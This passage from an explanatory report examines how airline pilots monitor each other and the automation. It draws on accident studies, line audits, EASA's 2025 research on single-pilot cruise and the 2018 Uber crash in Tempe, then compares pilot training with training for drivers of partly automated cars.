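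The pilot flying also challenges the pilot monitoring. At some airlines, the pilot monitoring sets the autopilot panel while the pilot flying steers by hand, so the pilot flying may have to point out that the approach mode is not armed. Either pilot may also have to deal first with unexpected behaviour from the automation. In another FAA example, a pilot changes the route and expects a level right turn, but the aircraft rolls left and pitches up. Without needing to discuss it first, the pilot flying immediately switches off the autopilot and autothrottle and flies the aircraft back to the intended path.

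### Keeping other work out of the way

The sterile cockpit rule, a US federal regulation from 1981, bars airline crews from nonessential activities during taxi, takeoff, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. They may not eat, chat or read anything unrelated to the flight. The rule followed accidents such as the 1974 crash of an Eastern Air Lines DC-9 near Charlotte, North Carolina, whose crew had been chatting during the approach.

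Required tasks can distract pilots as much as conversation does. Sumwalt and colleagues cite a NASA analysis of 200 confidential incident reports that involved poor monitoring. In 89% of the monitoring errors, a pilot was busy with another task, and in 30% the task was programming the flight management system. Three-quarters of the errors happened while the aircraft was climbing, descending or on approach. Pilots choose which incidents to report, so the figures don't measure how common such errors are, but they suggest when an airline should keep its pilots free to monitor.

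The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) advises airlines to identify "areas of vulnerability", the parts of a flight in which the aircraft is most likely to leave its intended path or the crew has least time to correct a deviation. The working group that wrote it included airlines, pilots' unions, NASA and the FAA. US Airways had charted such areas by 2002. Its chart showed level cruise as less vulnerable than taxiing, the last 1,000 feet before levelling off, the descent and landing, and any moment when the crew expected a new clearance.

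The airline then moves whatever tasks it can out of the vulnerable periods. Pilots programme the computer, put charts away, listen to the airport's recorded weather and brief the approach while still in cruise. The FAA describes an airline that required a passenger announcement at 10,000 feet, when crews were likely to be changing radio frequencies and receiving new altitudes. The airline eventually noticed that the announcement took one pilot away from monitoring, and dropped the requirement.

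US Airways had some evidence that briefing the approach before the descent reduces errors. Crews who briefed after starting down made 1.6 times as many errors in the rest of the flight as crews who briefed beforehand. Some of the late crews may have fallen behind for another reason, such as a last-minute runway change, so the timing of the briefing may not explain the whole difference.

### One descent, step by step

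Suppose an airliner is descending through 31,000 feet with the autopilot on. The first officer is flying and the captain is monitoring. A controller clears the aircraft to 24,000 feet. Airlines divide the work in slightly different ways, but a typical version looks like this:

| Moment | First officer (flying) | Captain (monitoring) | Mistake this can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clearance arrives | Listens | Reads the altitude back to the controller | A misheard number |
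| Setting the altitude | Sets 24,000 on the panel, points at it and says it | Looks at the figure, points at it and repeats it | A wrong number on the panel |
| Checking the mode | Reads the active mode aloud | Checks the mode and that the aircraft is descending | An autopilot in the wrong mode |
| At 25,000 feet | Puts other tasks aside and watches the altimeter | Says "one thousand to go" and watches too | An autopilot that is not preparing to level off |
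| At 24,000 feet | Checks that the aircraft levels off and corrects it if it does not | Calls out any overshoot and, if two calls bring no response, takes control | A descent through the cleared altitude |

The pointing makes both pilots look at the same number. But if both mishear the clearance as 14,000 feet, they will point at the wrong figure and agree on it. The controller then has to catch the mistake when the captain reads the altitude back.

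The callout at 25,000 feet also has to come from the captain's own reading of the altimeter. Many airliners sound a chime at about the same moment, but the chime depends on the altitude the pilots have set. If they had set 14,000, no chime would sound at 25,000 feet. The captain would notice if they remembered the clearance, but might not if they had got used to waiting for the chime.

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes a real flight that received this clearance. The first officer set the new altitude and called it out, but the captain was distracted by a conversation and did not verify it. The sterile cockpit rule would not have prevented the conversation at that height.

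### Checklists before and after the fact

Pilots do most routine preparation from memory, setting switches in a fixed order around the panel, called a flow. One pilot then reads a short checklist of the most critical items, and the other looks at each one and answers with its actual state. The reply to "landing gear" is "down, three green", for the three lights that show the wheels are locked in place. The checklist guards against skipped steps, because the routine is so familiar that a pilot may mistake a memory from the previous flight for one from this flight.

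In an emergency, one pilot usually reads out a step and one of them carries it out before they go on to the next. With this "read-do" checklist, the crew don't have to rely on memory under stress for a procedure they may never have used outside a simulator. Some emergencies leave no time to find the page, so pilots memorise a few first actions. The FAA advises airlines to avoid these memory items where possible, and otherwise to keep them to fewer than three and free of decisions.

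Pilots sometimes skip the flow and use a routine checklist as a read-do list. This saves time, but it turns two passes over the panel into one and leaves out anything not on the card. At one airline that Dismukes and Berman studied, the descent flow included a scan of the instruments for failure warnings but the checklist did not, so a pilot who went straight to the checklist would miss that scan.

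A crew can miss an error both when preparing the aircraft and when running the checklists. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its cabin pressure control set to manual, apparently since maintenance work. The crew missed the setting during their preparations, on the checklist before engine start and again on the checklist after takeoff. When an alarm warned that the cabin was losing pressure, they apparently mistook it for one about the takeoff settings, and they kept climbing until they lost consciousness. All 121 people on board died. The crew could have used an emergency checklist to deal with the pressure problem, but only if they had recognised it.

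### What accidents can and cannot show

The best-known evidence of monitoring failure is a 1994 study by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reviewed 37 airline accidents over 12 years that it had attributed to crew error. In 31 of them (84%), it found that pilots had monitored inadequately or had not challenged an error. Sumwalt and colleagues report that the board counted 70 such failures. In 53 of these, a pilot failed to catch an error that caused the accident, and in another 12 the missed error contributed to it.

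These figures show that a second pilot could have stopped many fatal mistakes. They don't measure how often monitoring fails, because a crew that catches its error in time seldom has an accident for the board to investigate. The board also usually couldn't tell from its accident files whether the pilot monitoring had missed the error or had seen it and said nothing. Answering both questions requires observing ordinary flights.

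### Sixty ordinary flights

Ben Berman, an airline pilot and co-author of the 2010 study, sat in the spare cockpit seat on 60 normal flights at three airlines. He recorded every deviation he saw from the airline's written procedures, however minor. He found 899, an average of 15 per flight. One flight had a single deviation and another had 38.

Berman also noted whether anyone caught and corrected each deviation. Overall, somebody did so for 18% of them. The rate varied enormously with the kind of mistake:

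| Kind of deviation | Number | Caught and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| All monitoring deviations | 391 | 6% |
| Late or missing callouts | 211 | 6% |
| Missing verifications | 113 | 1% |
| All checklist deviations | 194 | 14% |
| All deviations in operating the aircraft | 314 | 35% |
| Wrong settings of aircraft systems | 62 | 52% |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 76% |
| Errors on the autopilot panel | 18 | 78% |

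The overall figure overstates the problem. Dismukes and Berman counted even a callout made just after the chime as a deviation, though it gave a colleague little reason to interrupt. They also estimated that crews deviated on well under 1% of their opportunities, since one airline's routine checklists alone contained 197 challenges and responses. Crews did much better with errors that could soon cause trouble. They or others, such as controllers, caught about three-quarters of the mistakes on the autopilot panel and in dealings with air traffic control.

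Even so, crews missed or ignored nearly half the wrong system settings, the same kind of mistake that began the Helios accident. For 31 of the flights, the researchers traced what happened after each deviation. About 89% had no visible effect, but 8.5% left the aircraft in a state the crew had to correct, such as the wrong speed or height. Most of the errors that crews miss do no harm because another safeguard works or nothing else is wrong that day.

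The crews' lapses on approach are harder to excuse. Airlines require an approach to be stable by a set height, usually 1,000 or 500 feet, meaning the aircraft is on the correct path at the right speed, in the landing configuration and with suitable engine power. If it is not, the crew must go around. Eleven of the 60 approaches were unstable at some point. Two crews fixed the problem before the set height and one went around. The other eight continued below that height and landed. All eight became stable before touchdown, five of them by 500 feet, but one became stable only at 200 feet and landed too far down the runway. In these approaches, the pilot monitoring often left out a required callout just when the pilot flying most needed to hear it.

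The study depended on one observer, who was sometimes too busy writing to see everything. He could judge where pilots were looking only from the direction of their heads. The pilots knew he was there, which may have made them more careful than usual. He could also have missed errors that both pilots missed, which would make the true share of errors caught even lower. On the other hand, pilots may have silently noticed and fixed some slips before he saw anything wrong.

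### Why pilots miss errors or keep quiet about them

Pilots made the "one thousand to go" call late or not at all about a third of the time. Dismukes and Berman give a persuasive account of why, though they call their explanations somewhat speculative because they could not observe what pilots were thinking. The call has to come within a few seconds, often while the pilot is doing something else, and the chime nearly always sounds anyway, which can make pilots complacent. Dismukes and Berman doubted that telling pilots to try harder would change much. They suggested that airlines might accept the chime as the prompt and put more effort into preventing mistakes when pilots set the altitude.

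Verification fails in a different way. A pilot who has seen three green landing gear lights thousands of times may glance at the panel, see what they expect and give the usual answer. A careless look at a correctly set switch does no harm, so pilots get no sign that their checks have become careless. Clumsy hand-flying, by contrast, shows up at once in the movement of the aircraft.

Pilots do not always mention the errors they notice. Captains who were monitoring caught 28% of the first officer's deviations, while first officers caught only 12% of the captain's. The observations could not show how much of this gap arose because first officers noticed less and how much because they said less. Simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite suggest that rank affects what pilots say. Captains tended to correct errors with commands, while first officers dropped hints and were less willing to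 speak if it would embarrass the captain. Pilots of both ranks most often said they had stayed silent because the error was too minor to mention, and next most often because they had not noticed it.

A pilot cannot always tell at the time which small errors will matter, though many are too minor to mention and a first officer who objects to every late callout will make the cockpit tense. Fixed deviation limits should help, since a pilot who calls out "twenty knots fast" because the manual requires it is not criticising anyone. None of the airlines in the study required the pilot monitoring to state the size of a deviation on an unstable approach, and Berman never heard a pilot do so.

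Familiarity with the other pilot seems to help too. Crews on their first flight together averaged 22 deviations, compared with 14 for crews who had flown together before. The first group had only eight flights, so the comparison is weak on its own, but the NTSB had also found that accident crews were often on their first day together.

Airlines can also undermine their own rules. If the manual requires stable approaches but managers press crews to save fuel and arrive on time, pilots may conclude that the airline isn't serious about the rule. The Flight Safety Foundation tells airlines to look for monitoring procedures that their senior pilots are unwilling to enforce. Leaving such a procedure in the manual teaches pilots that they can ignore other procedures too.

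### Line audits

Many airlines now make similar observations themselves. In a line operations safety audit, trained observers ride on ordinary flights and record the difficulties a crew meets, the errors it makes and how it deals with them. The aim is to learn about normal operations, so the airline does not use the results to punish crews.

In 2002, when the University of Texas's audit archive held more than 2,000 flights, Sumwalt and colleagues reported that crews had failed to detect 64% of their unintentional errors. Dismukes and Berman cite an earlier analysis in which crews caught 36% of errors, double the rate in their own study. Their rate was probably lower because Berman deliberately recorded trivial deviations that most auditors would ignore. In a flight simulator study, crews dealt with 63% of errors, but a simulator leaves out many of the pressures and interruptions of an airline's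 working day. The rates differ because the researchers counted different things, so none of them is the true success rate of cockpit monitoring.

The Flight Safety Foundation reports that crews whom audit observers rated "poor" or "marginal" at monitoring and cross-checking had three times as many mismanaged errors as those rated "good" or "outstanding". A mismanaged error is one that leads to a further error or puts the aircraft in an unwanted state. The comparison suggests that good monitoring helps crews manage errors, but an observer who has just watched a crew mishandle several errors is likely to rate its monitoring low. Crews that monitor badly may also be tired, rushed or less skilled in other ways.

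### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the 777. The instructor beside him was the pilot monitoring, and a third pilot watched from a seat behind them. The signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to rely more than usual on sight to manage the descent.

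According to the NTSB's investigation, the aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected an unsuitable autopilot mode while trying to descend. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. Together, these actions stopped the autothrottle from controlling the speed, but he believed it was still doing so.

At 500 feet, about half a minute before impact, the speed had just fallen to the target of 137 knots. The engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the roughly 700 it needed. Asiana's procedures required a go-around from an unstable approach at that height, but nobody called for one. The third pilot had warned earlier about the rate of descent, but no one mentioned the falling speed until the last few seconds. At about 200 feet the crew realised they were low and slow. They began to go around below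 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. Its tail hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

An advisory committee to the FAA later named the Asiana flight, Colgan Air 3407 and Air France 447 as three flights that exemplified every kind of monitoring deficiency. The committee also blamed such failures on inadequate airline procedures and poor training. The NTSB thought the Asiana crew had probably watched the speed too little because of high workload, fatigue, reliance on the automation and an expectation that the speed would be right. The two-challenge rule could not help them while nobody was challenging the speed. The instructor, whose job was to notice it, had also assumed the autothrottle was holding it.

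## What is lost when one person watches alone?

A second watcher does not guarantee safety. Three pilots were in the Asiana cockpit, and none of them mentioned the falling speed until the last few seconds. Seeing what goes wrong without a second watcher can show what that person adds. European researchers have tested this with airline pilots in simulators. Uber had its test drivers work alone on public roads, starting a few months before one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

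### The proposal to fly with one pilot in cruise

Long flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns to rest. Aircraft manufacturers approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) with an idea that would require fewer pilots. Two pilots would handle the takeoff, climb, descent and landing together, but in cruise one would sleep while the other flew alone. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations. A more distant idea, single-pilot operations, would leave one person in the cockpit for the whole flight.

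Airline pilots already spend short periods in sole charge. European guidance lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control. The manufacturers' proposal would leave one pilot alone for two to two and a half hours.

EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and published the results in June 2025. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes how the researchers took about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, and listed what two pilots do in each. They then asked what would change if one of the two were asleep. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. They made a reasoned judgement about the hazards but did not estimate how many more accidents lone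 flying would cause.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment, on decisions and workload. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the other, on sleep, fatigue and boredom.

| | Niedermeier and Buch | Fischer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Airbus A350 | Airbus A320 |
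| Crews | 9 | 5 |
| Pilot left alone | Usually the junior pilot | The captain |
| Resting pilot | Waited outside, awake | Slept in the cockpit seat |
| Emergency | A passenger's heart attack; a double hydraulic failure | An airport closure, then an engine fire |

### Nobody to check a decision

In the A350 study's medical scenario, the cabin crew called the lone pilot four times in 35 minutes about a sick passenger, and on the last call a doctor wanted the plane to land at once. In the other scenario, one hydraulic system failed and then a second. Each crew flew both scenarios, for a total of 18 flights. In eight of them, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty. In four of those, the crew changed the choice after the captain returned.

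One pilot had chosen Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed it. When the captain came back, the pilot had to explain what he had done and why, and this was enough for him to find the mistake himself. Routine talk about position helped the pilots in Casner's 2006 study in much the same way.

Another lone pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure. He noticed because the aircraft sounded a second warning, and he blamed his workload.

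These incidents are informative, but the experiment had no flights with two pilots on duty throughout, so it cannot show how many of the same mistakes an ordinary crew would have made. In a different crew, it was the captain who first chose Lisbon and missed the closure. Niedermeier and Buch treat the four changes of airport as corrections, though a captain may simply prefer a different airport. With both pilots back at work, three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations. They then flew on for about an hour to reach a longer runway, despite the aircraft's instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not establish whether the crews had left it out deliberately.

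Zon and Roelen thought that an aircraft system could cross-check a lone pilot's predictable tasks, but that the technology of the time could not check every task and decision. Lone pilots would have to check the rest themselves, and a pilot who has misunderstood something is likely to misunderstand it again when checking.

### Nobody to notice a sleeping pilot

When a pilot falls ill or dozes off, the other pilot can notice, but not instantly. In a 1971 simulation in which one pilot pretended to be subtly incapacitated, the other took between 30 seconds and four minutes to realise, and 90 seconds on average. Zon and Roelen took that average as the standard that any replacement for the second pilot should meet, and judged that no existing equipment could match a human colleague. Their main worry was partial incapacitation, in which a pilot still moves and talks but no longer thinks clearly.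 A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but might not recognise such a subtle problem, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Sudden illness is rare among airline pilots, but fatigue is not. Fatigue was the most common kind of impairment in the survey, and many pilots wrote that they had fallen asleep at the controls or had seen a colleague do so.

Pilots in the A320 experiment arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep and began flying at six. Half an hour later, the first officer put on a sleeping mask and earplugs, leaving the captain effectively alone. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue during their time alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Two crews completed the full two and a half hours, and both of their captains also reported strong boredom.

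The captains said they were probably more tired than they would have been on a real flight, because the experiment did not allow them coffee or food. After so little sleep, some would have been tired even with a colleague present. But watching alone also took away some of the ways pilots keep themselves awake. The captains moved about less and called the cabin and air traffic control less often than they would have liked, because they did not want to wake the first officer. One captain felt less tired when his colleague returned to duty, and thought this was partly because he was no longer alone. The other captain who completed the period felt no different.

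### Waking the other pilot

The lone pilot can wake a sleeping colleague. How much this helps depends on sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, which can last up to 35 minutes. In three of the A320 crews, the researchers announced an airport closure after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and started an engine fire three minutes later.

These crews took the first steps against the fire about as quickly as the two crews whose first officer had been awake for an hour. They took longer to clear the warning, averaging 6.1 minutes compared with 2.3, but one slow crew accounted for most of the gap, and Fischer and colleagues did not consider that step urgent. In one crew, the first officer judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own actions as best he could. Another captain said he deliberately worked more slowly after the airport closed,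 to give his colleague time to wake up. Five crews are too few to show whether grogginess slows a crew down, but these two cases show that it can add to the work of the pilot who is awake.

The A350 crews had a rule that the returning captain must not help or join in decisions for 15 minutes. In five of the nine medical flights and six of the nine hydraulic ones, the captain did not fully follow it. Pilots called the rule artificial, and a captain who is legally responsible for the aircraft will find it hard to sit and watch. These captains had been waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar, so their help was probably sound. A captain who has just woken from deep sleep may wrongly feel just as ready, since people judge their own sleep inertia poorly.

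The lone pilot also has to be willing to wake someone. In the medical scenario, four pilots called the captain back after the first or second message from the cabin. The other five waited until the fourth message, when a diversion was inevitable. Those who called early generally had an easier time because they could share the planning. Almost all the pilots said it was awkward to wake a colleague for what might turn out to be nothing, and first officers thought waking a captain would be worse. First officers are similarly reluctant to point out a captain's errors in ordinary cockpits, where they don't have to wake the captain first.

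If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can think clearly for only about 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time, and the researchers could not say whether this was feasible.

### Breaks and workload

The lone pilot cannot leave the seat or even unfasten the belt, because turbulence can come without warning. The average time between a healthy pilot's toilet visits is a little over two hours, about the length of the proposed shift, and various medical conditions shorten it. A pilot who cannot wait would leave the aircraft to someone who had just woken up. Zon and Roelen treat this as a case in which one pilot is incapacitated and the other impaired. Some of the A320 pilots thought toilet breaks might be a bigger problem than fatigue.

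Workload depended heavily on the pilot and the problem. During the medical emergency, pilots flying alone gave mental demand a median rating of 3 out of 10. In the hydraulic failure, three of the nine lone pilots gave ratings between 8 and 10, while another rated every kind of workload close to zero. All the pilots had a working autopilot and an aircraft that displayed its failures clearly. Several said the same failure would have been much harder to handle alone in an older or less automated Airbus.

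### What the study concluded

The study examined whether one-pilot cruise could be as safe as today's two-pilot flying. Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA was slightly more cautious, saying that equivalence "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" within the limits of the research and with the current cockpit design as a reference.

This puts the burden of proof on those who want the change, but it does not show that one-pilot cruise is dangerous. The manufacturers had told the researchers that new aircraft would have systems for detecting incapacitation and supporting the lone pilot, but gave no details, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. They mostly assessed a cockpit that nobody was proposing to use unchanged. The two experiments involved 14 crews in total, too few to estimate how often rare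 failures would happen or to treat the quick response to the engine fire as evidence that lone flying is safe.

The strongest part of the study is its account of what only the second pilot currently does on board, which hardly depends on sample size. Without a second alert pilot, an aircraft loses a check on decisions and a fairly quick way of discovering that the first pilot is asleep. Evidence is missing on whether equipment could replace these two safeguards.

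EASA said that a future "Smart Cockpit" might reopen the question. It would need to reduce workload, monitor the crew's alertness and performance, and deal with security threats. The technology would first have to prove useful on flights with two pilots, and the agency said its rulemaking would focus on that. Gilbert noted in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the agency had already signalled this course in its January 2025 safety plan. According to FLYER, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considered the idea stalled for now.

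In August 2025, the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) went further in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper for the assembly of the UN's civil aviation body. They argued that automation should support two pilots and never replace one. They also warned that junior pilots would lose time learning from senior ones, a loss that simulator studies of single flights would not detect. The paper quotes the European conclusion accurately, but then says that IFALPA "concurs" that the risks are beyond tolerable levels, which the European study had not said.

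Unions and manufacturers seem to agree on much of the problem, despite their different interests in protecting jobs and selling aircraft. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, list the aims that Airbus set out for one-pilot cruise in a 2022 presentation. These include managing drowsiness and incapacitation, reducing workload, guarding against errors and allowing a safe toilet break, and they correspond closely to the hazards the study found. The two sides disagree about whether engineers can solve these problems.

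### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental self-driving system was driving the car, a Volvo, while a test driver, or operator, sat at the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. It was meant to do the whole driving task one day, but because it was unfinished, the operator had the same job as the driver of a Level 2 car.

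Uber originally put two people in each test car. The one at the wheel watched the road, while the one in the passenger seat logged events on a computer. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut this to one operator less than five months before the crash, and that competitors such as General Motors' Cruise used two.

The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes. As the car approached Herzberg, she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the NTSB as saying she looked away "for an extended period". Fortune reported that she was watching a video. She looked back at the road about one second before impact.

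The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was going around 40 mph and was more than 300 feet away. But the system alternated between classifying her as a vehicle and giving her other labels, Smart Cities Dive reported. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the investigation, it started tracking her afresh each time the label changed, so it did not determine that she was moving into the car's path.

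| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object ahead but did not recognise a pedestrian |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around the object, treating it as stationary |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent |
| 0.2 | Alerted the operator that it had started to slow down |

Uber had disabled its system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. It had also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The operator was therefore the only defence in an emergency, and the alert came far too late to help her. She grabbed the wheel, but she had needed to take over several seconds earlier, without a prompt.

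The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also held Uber responsible for failing to recognise or guard against that risk. Cameras in the car recorded the operators, but the company rarely checked the recordings. Fortune reports that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

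The NTSB found that a new display had made the logging simpler. But by removing the second operator, Uber gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard against complacency. The investigators thought this also made Uber's neglect of its recordings more serious, because nobody else was in the car to see what the operator was doing.

A second operator, whose job was to log events on a computer, might well have been looking down too and missed Herzberg. It seems more likely that they would have prevented the crash by making the phone embarrassing to use, or by telling the operator to put it away. The A320 captains had a colleague within arm's reach the whole time, but he was asleep and could do neither.

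A single crash cannot show how much difference a second operator would have made. Uber had removed several defences, and any one of them might have been enough to prevent the crash. The company told investigators that its later software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, which would have made the operator's lapse harmless. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The NTSB said these steps began to address the failures of oversight. Uber introduced both steps together with the software changes, so later results could not show how much the second operator contributed.

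### Small aircraft with one pilot

People have flown alone since the first aeroplanes, and one pilot can still legally fly many aircraft. European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in jets and in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. In other aircraft, one pilot may carry paying passengers under certain training and equipment conditions. Instrument flights, for example, require an autopilot that can at least hold a heading and an altitude. Regulators have also certified several small business jets, including the HondaJet, for a single pilot.

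The most direct accident comparison concerns pilots who became incapacitated in the 1980s. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck take it from a 1993 FAA circular based on NTSB records:

| US flights, 1980–1989 | Incapacitated pilots | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Charter and other on-demand flights | 32 | 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights |
| Scheduled airline flights | 51 | The other pilot recovered the aircraft every time |

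The contrast is large because an aircraft with no conscious pilot and no automatic landing system will crash. But the figures overstate what a second pilot adds overall. They come from accident records, which might omit a charter flight that landed safely after one of its two pilots collapsed. They don't include hours flown, so they can't show how often either kind of flight gets into trouble. They also cover only cases in which a pilot had stopped functioning, so they don't measure how well one or two conscious pilots monitor an autopilot.

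Comparing accidents across all one-pilot and two-pilot flights would capture other differences besides the number of pilots. Small aircraft meet less demanding standards for system failures than airliners do, and their pilots may have less training. For crew resource management, which covers communication and shared work in the cockpit, EASA proposed at least 24 hours of initial training for multi-pilot flying and eight for flying a complex aircraft alone. A fairer test would compare one-pilot and two-pilot flights in the same model of business jet. Even then, operators who pay for a second pilot when the rules don't require one are probably more careful in other ways.

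The legality of single-pilot flying is also weak evidence that it is as safe as flying with two pilots. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck explain that regulators allow it partly because a crash would kill fewer people. They rejected simply extending the rules for small aircraft to airliners, since that would hold airliners to a lower safety standard.

### Can a passenger be the second watcher?

Under some plans for single-pilot airliners, someone else on board, such as a flight attendant or a pilot travelling to work, would help land the aircraft in place of a co-pilot if the pilot fell ill. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck pointed out that the airline would need a trained person on every flight, which would use up some of the savings, and that this person would have trouble staying in practice.

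Rules for small aircraft require much less of passengers. On some single-pilot flights, a passenger may sit in the empty pilot's seat if they know the safety procedures and do not interfere. Some aircraft have an emergency system that can land the plane automatically when a passenger presses a button, so the passenger only has to recognise that the pilot can no longer fly.

A car passenger is better placed than most of these people. Many passengers can drive, and they have nearly the same view of the road as the driver. They can also see whether the driver is asleep or holding a phone. The Uber car had no passenger to notice this. On a long, dull motorway journey, talking may also help keep the driver awake.

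A passenger, however, has no duty to watch and may well be asleep or on a phone. They have no brake pedal and usually know even less than the driver about what the automation can handle. A warning also takes time, because the passenger must notice the hazard and decide that the car is not dealing with it, and the driver must then understand the warning and act. In Tempe, where 5.6 seconds were available, an alert passenger might have been able to warn the driver in time. A warning two seconds before impact would barely have given the driver time to look up. A lively conversation can also distract the driver. The talk that helped the pilots in Casner's study was about navigation, whereas families in a car rarely discuss its position in the lane.

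A passenger is therefore more likely to help with a problem that builds up over minutes, such as drowsiness or a phone in the driver's hand, than with a stopped lorry ahead. Carmakers cannot count on even that help, because many drivers travel alone.

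## What are pilots trained to do that drivers are not, and does training drivers help?

A pilot has to qualify on a particular type of airliner before supervising its autopilot, and goes back for more training and checks every year. A driver needs only an ordinary licence to switch on a Level 2 system, and may not know much about what it can handle. If pilots' training explains why they cope better than drivers, some version of it might help on the road.

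### Qualifying to fly an airliner

US federal rules normally require an airline pilot to have 1,500 hours of flying to obtain an airline transport pilot certificate, though former military pilots can qualify with 750 and graduates of approved university courses with 1,000. Candidates must also take a course of at least 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in simulators. The course covers automation and subjects such as stalls, bad weather and leadership.

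The pilot then needs a type rating, a qualification to fly one type of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737. The training usually takes several weeks in the classroom and simulator and ends with a practical test. After that, the pilot flies with passengers under a check pilot's supervision, generally for at least 25 hours in a jet, and must fly 100 hours within 120 days to consolidate the new skills.

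American rules require captains to return to the simulator every six months and first officers every 12, although many airlines follow FAA-approved programmes with different intervals. European rules require a check every six months but let first officers start with a few hundred hours of flying, so the American requirement of 1,500 hours is not a universal minimum for supervising an autopilot.

According to Casner and Hutchins, airlines first taught automation by adding pages to the manual, which grew from 342 pages for a 1970 Boeing 727 to about 2,700 for a modern Airbus A320. Few people expected pilots to remember all of that, or even read it. Airlines then began to teach pilots how the automation works, how their attention drifts when it is on, and how to work with it as a fallible member of the team. Pilots new to automated aircraft who tended to trust the computer over their own judgement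 received "turn-it-off training".

### Qualifying to supervise a car

| Requirement | US airline pilot | US driver of a Level 2 car |
|---|---|---|
| General licence | Airline transport pilot certificate | Ordinary driving licence |
| Training on the model | Type rating with a practical test | None |
| Supervised use | Generally 25 hours with a check pilot | None |
| Return to training | Every 6 months (captain) or 12 (first officer) | None |
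| Switching to a different model | Usually another type rating | None |

A buyer may get a demonstration at the dealership, but Casner and Hutchins cite research that found the quality of these demonstrations varied greatly. Someone who rents a car or borrows a neighbour's may get no instruction. Most drivers neither seek nor receive formal instruction and learn mainly by trial and error, according to *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025), a project for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety.

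Drivers can learn which button to press by trial and error, but this is a poor way to learn that the car will not brake for a stopped lorry, because they may encounter that situation only once. Drivers also start with some misconceptions. In one survey that Casner and Hutchins cite, 70% of drivers believed they could already buy an autonomous car, and 11% would consider napping, reading a newspaper or watching a film with a highway system switched on.

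### Emergencies that pilots expect

A simulator lets pilots practise emergencies that most will never meet in flight. But the rules specify many of the events, so pilots know roughly what to expect. For example, they arrive ready for an engine to fail on takeoff and know which response the examiner wants.

In 2013, Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested whether pilots still give these rehearsed responses when an emergency surprises them. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) explains that the question arose from crashes in which pilots had not applied their training. Eighteen airline pilots dealt with three emergencies from their regular training in a Boeing 747-400 simulator: a stall, wind shear and an engine failure on takeoff. Each emergency occurred once in the familiar way and once in less predictable circumstances.

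The pilots responded correctly and much like one another when the emergency came as it did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when it surprised them. They had practised the response many times but had rarely practised recognising the problem and choosing what to do. Casner and his colleagues concluded that some of this training produces memorised routines that transfer only modestly to other situations.

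As a remedy, they proposed less predictable training. Researchers in the Netherlands later tried it with pilots in a simulator and found that unpredictable, varied practice improved performance in an unexpected situation. The pilots who had practised this way were no better in familiar tests, so a standard check might have missed the benefit.

This is discouraging for driver training, since almost every real emergency on the road is unexpected. A driver who has practised taking over when a voice says "construction ahead" has learned how to respond, but may still fail to recognise that the car has not detected a stationary vehicle.

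### Skills that fade

Pilots also worry that they will forget how to fly by hand. Casner, Geven and two colleagues tested whether this happens in 2014 with 16 active 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew with and without the autopilot, with and without the navigation computer, and through three instrument failures. A second pilot carried out routine tasks but did not offer advice or point out mistakes.

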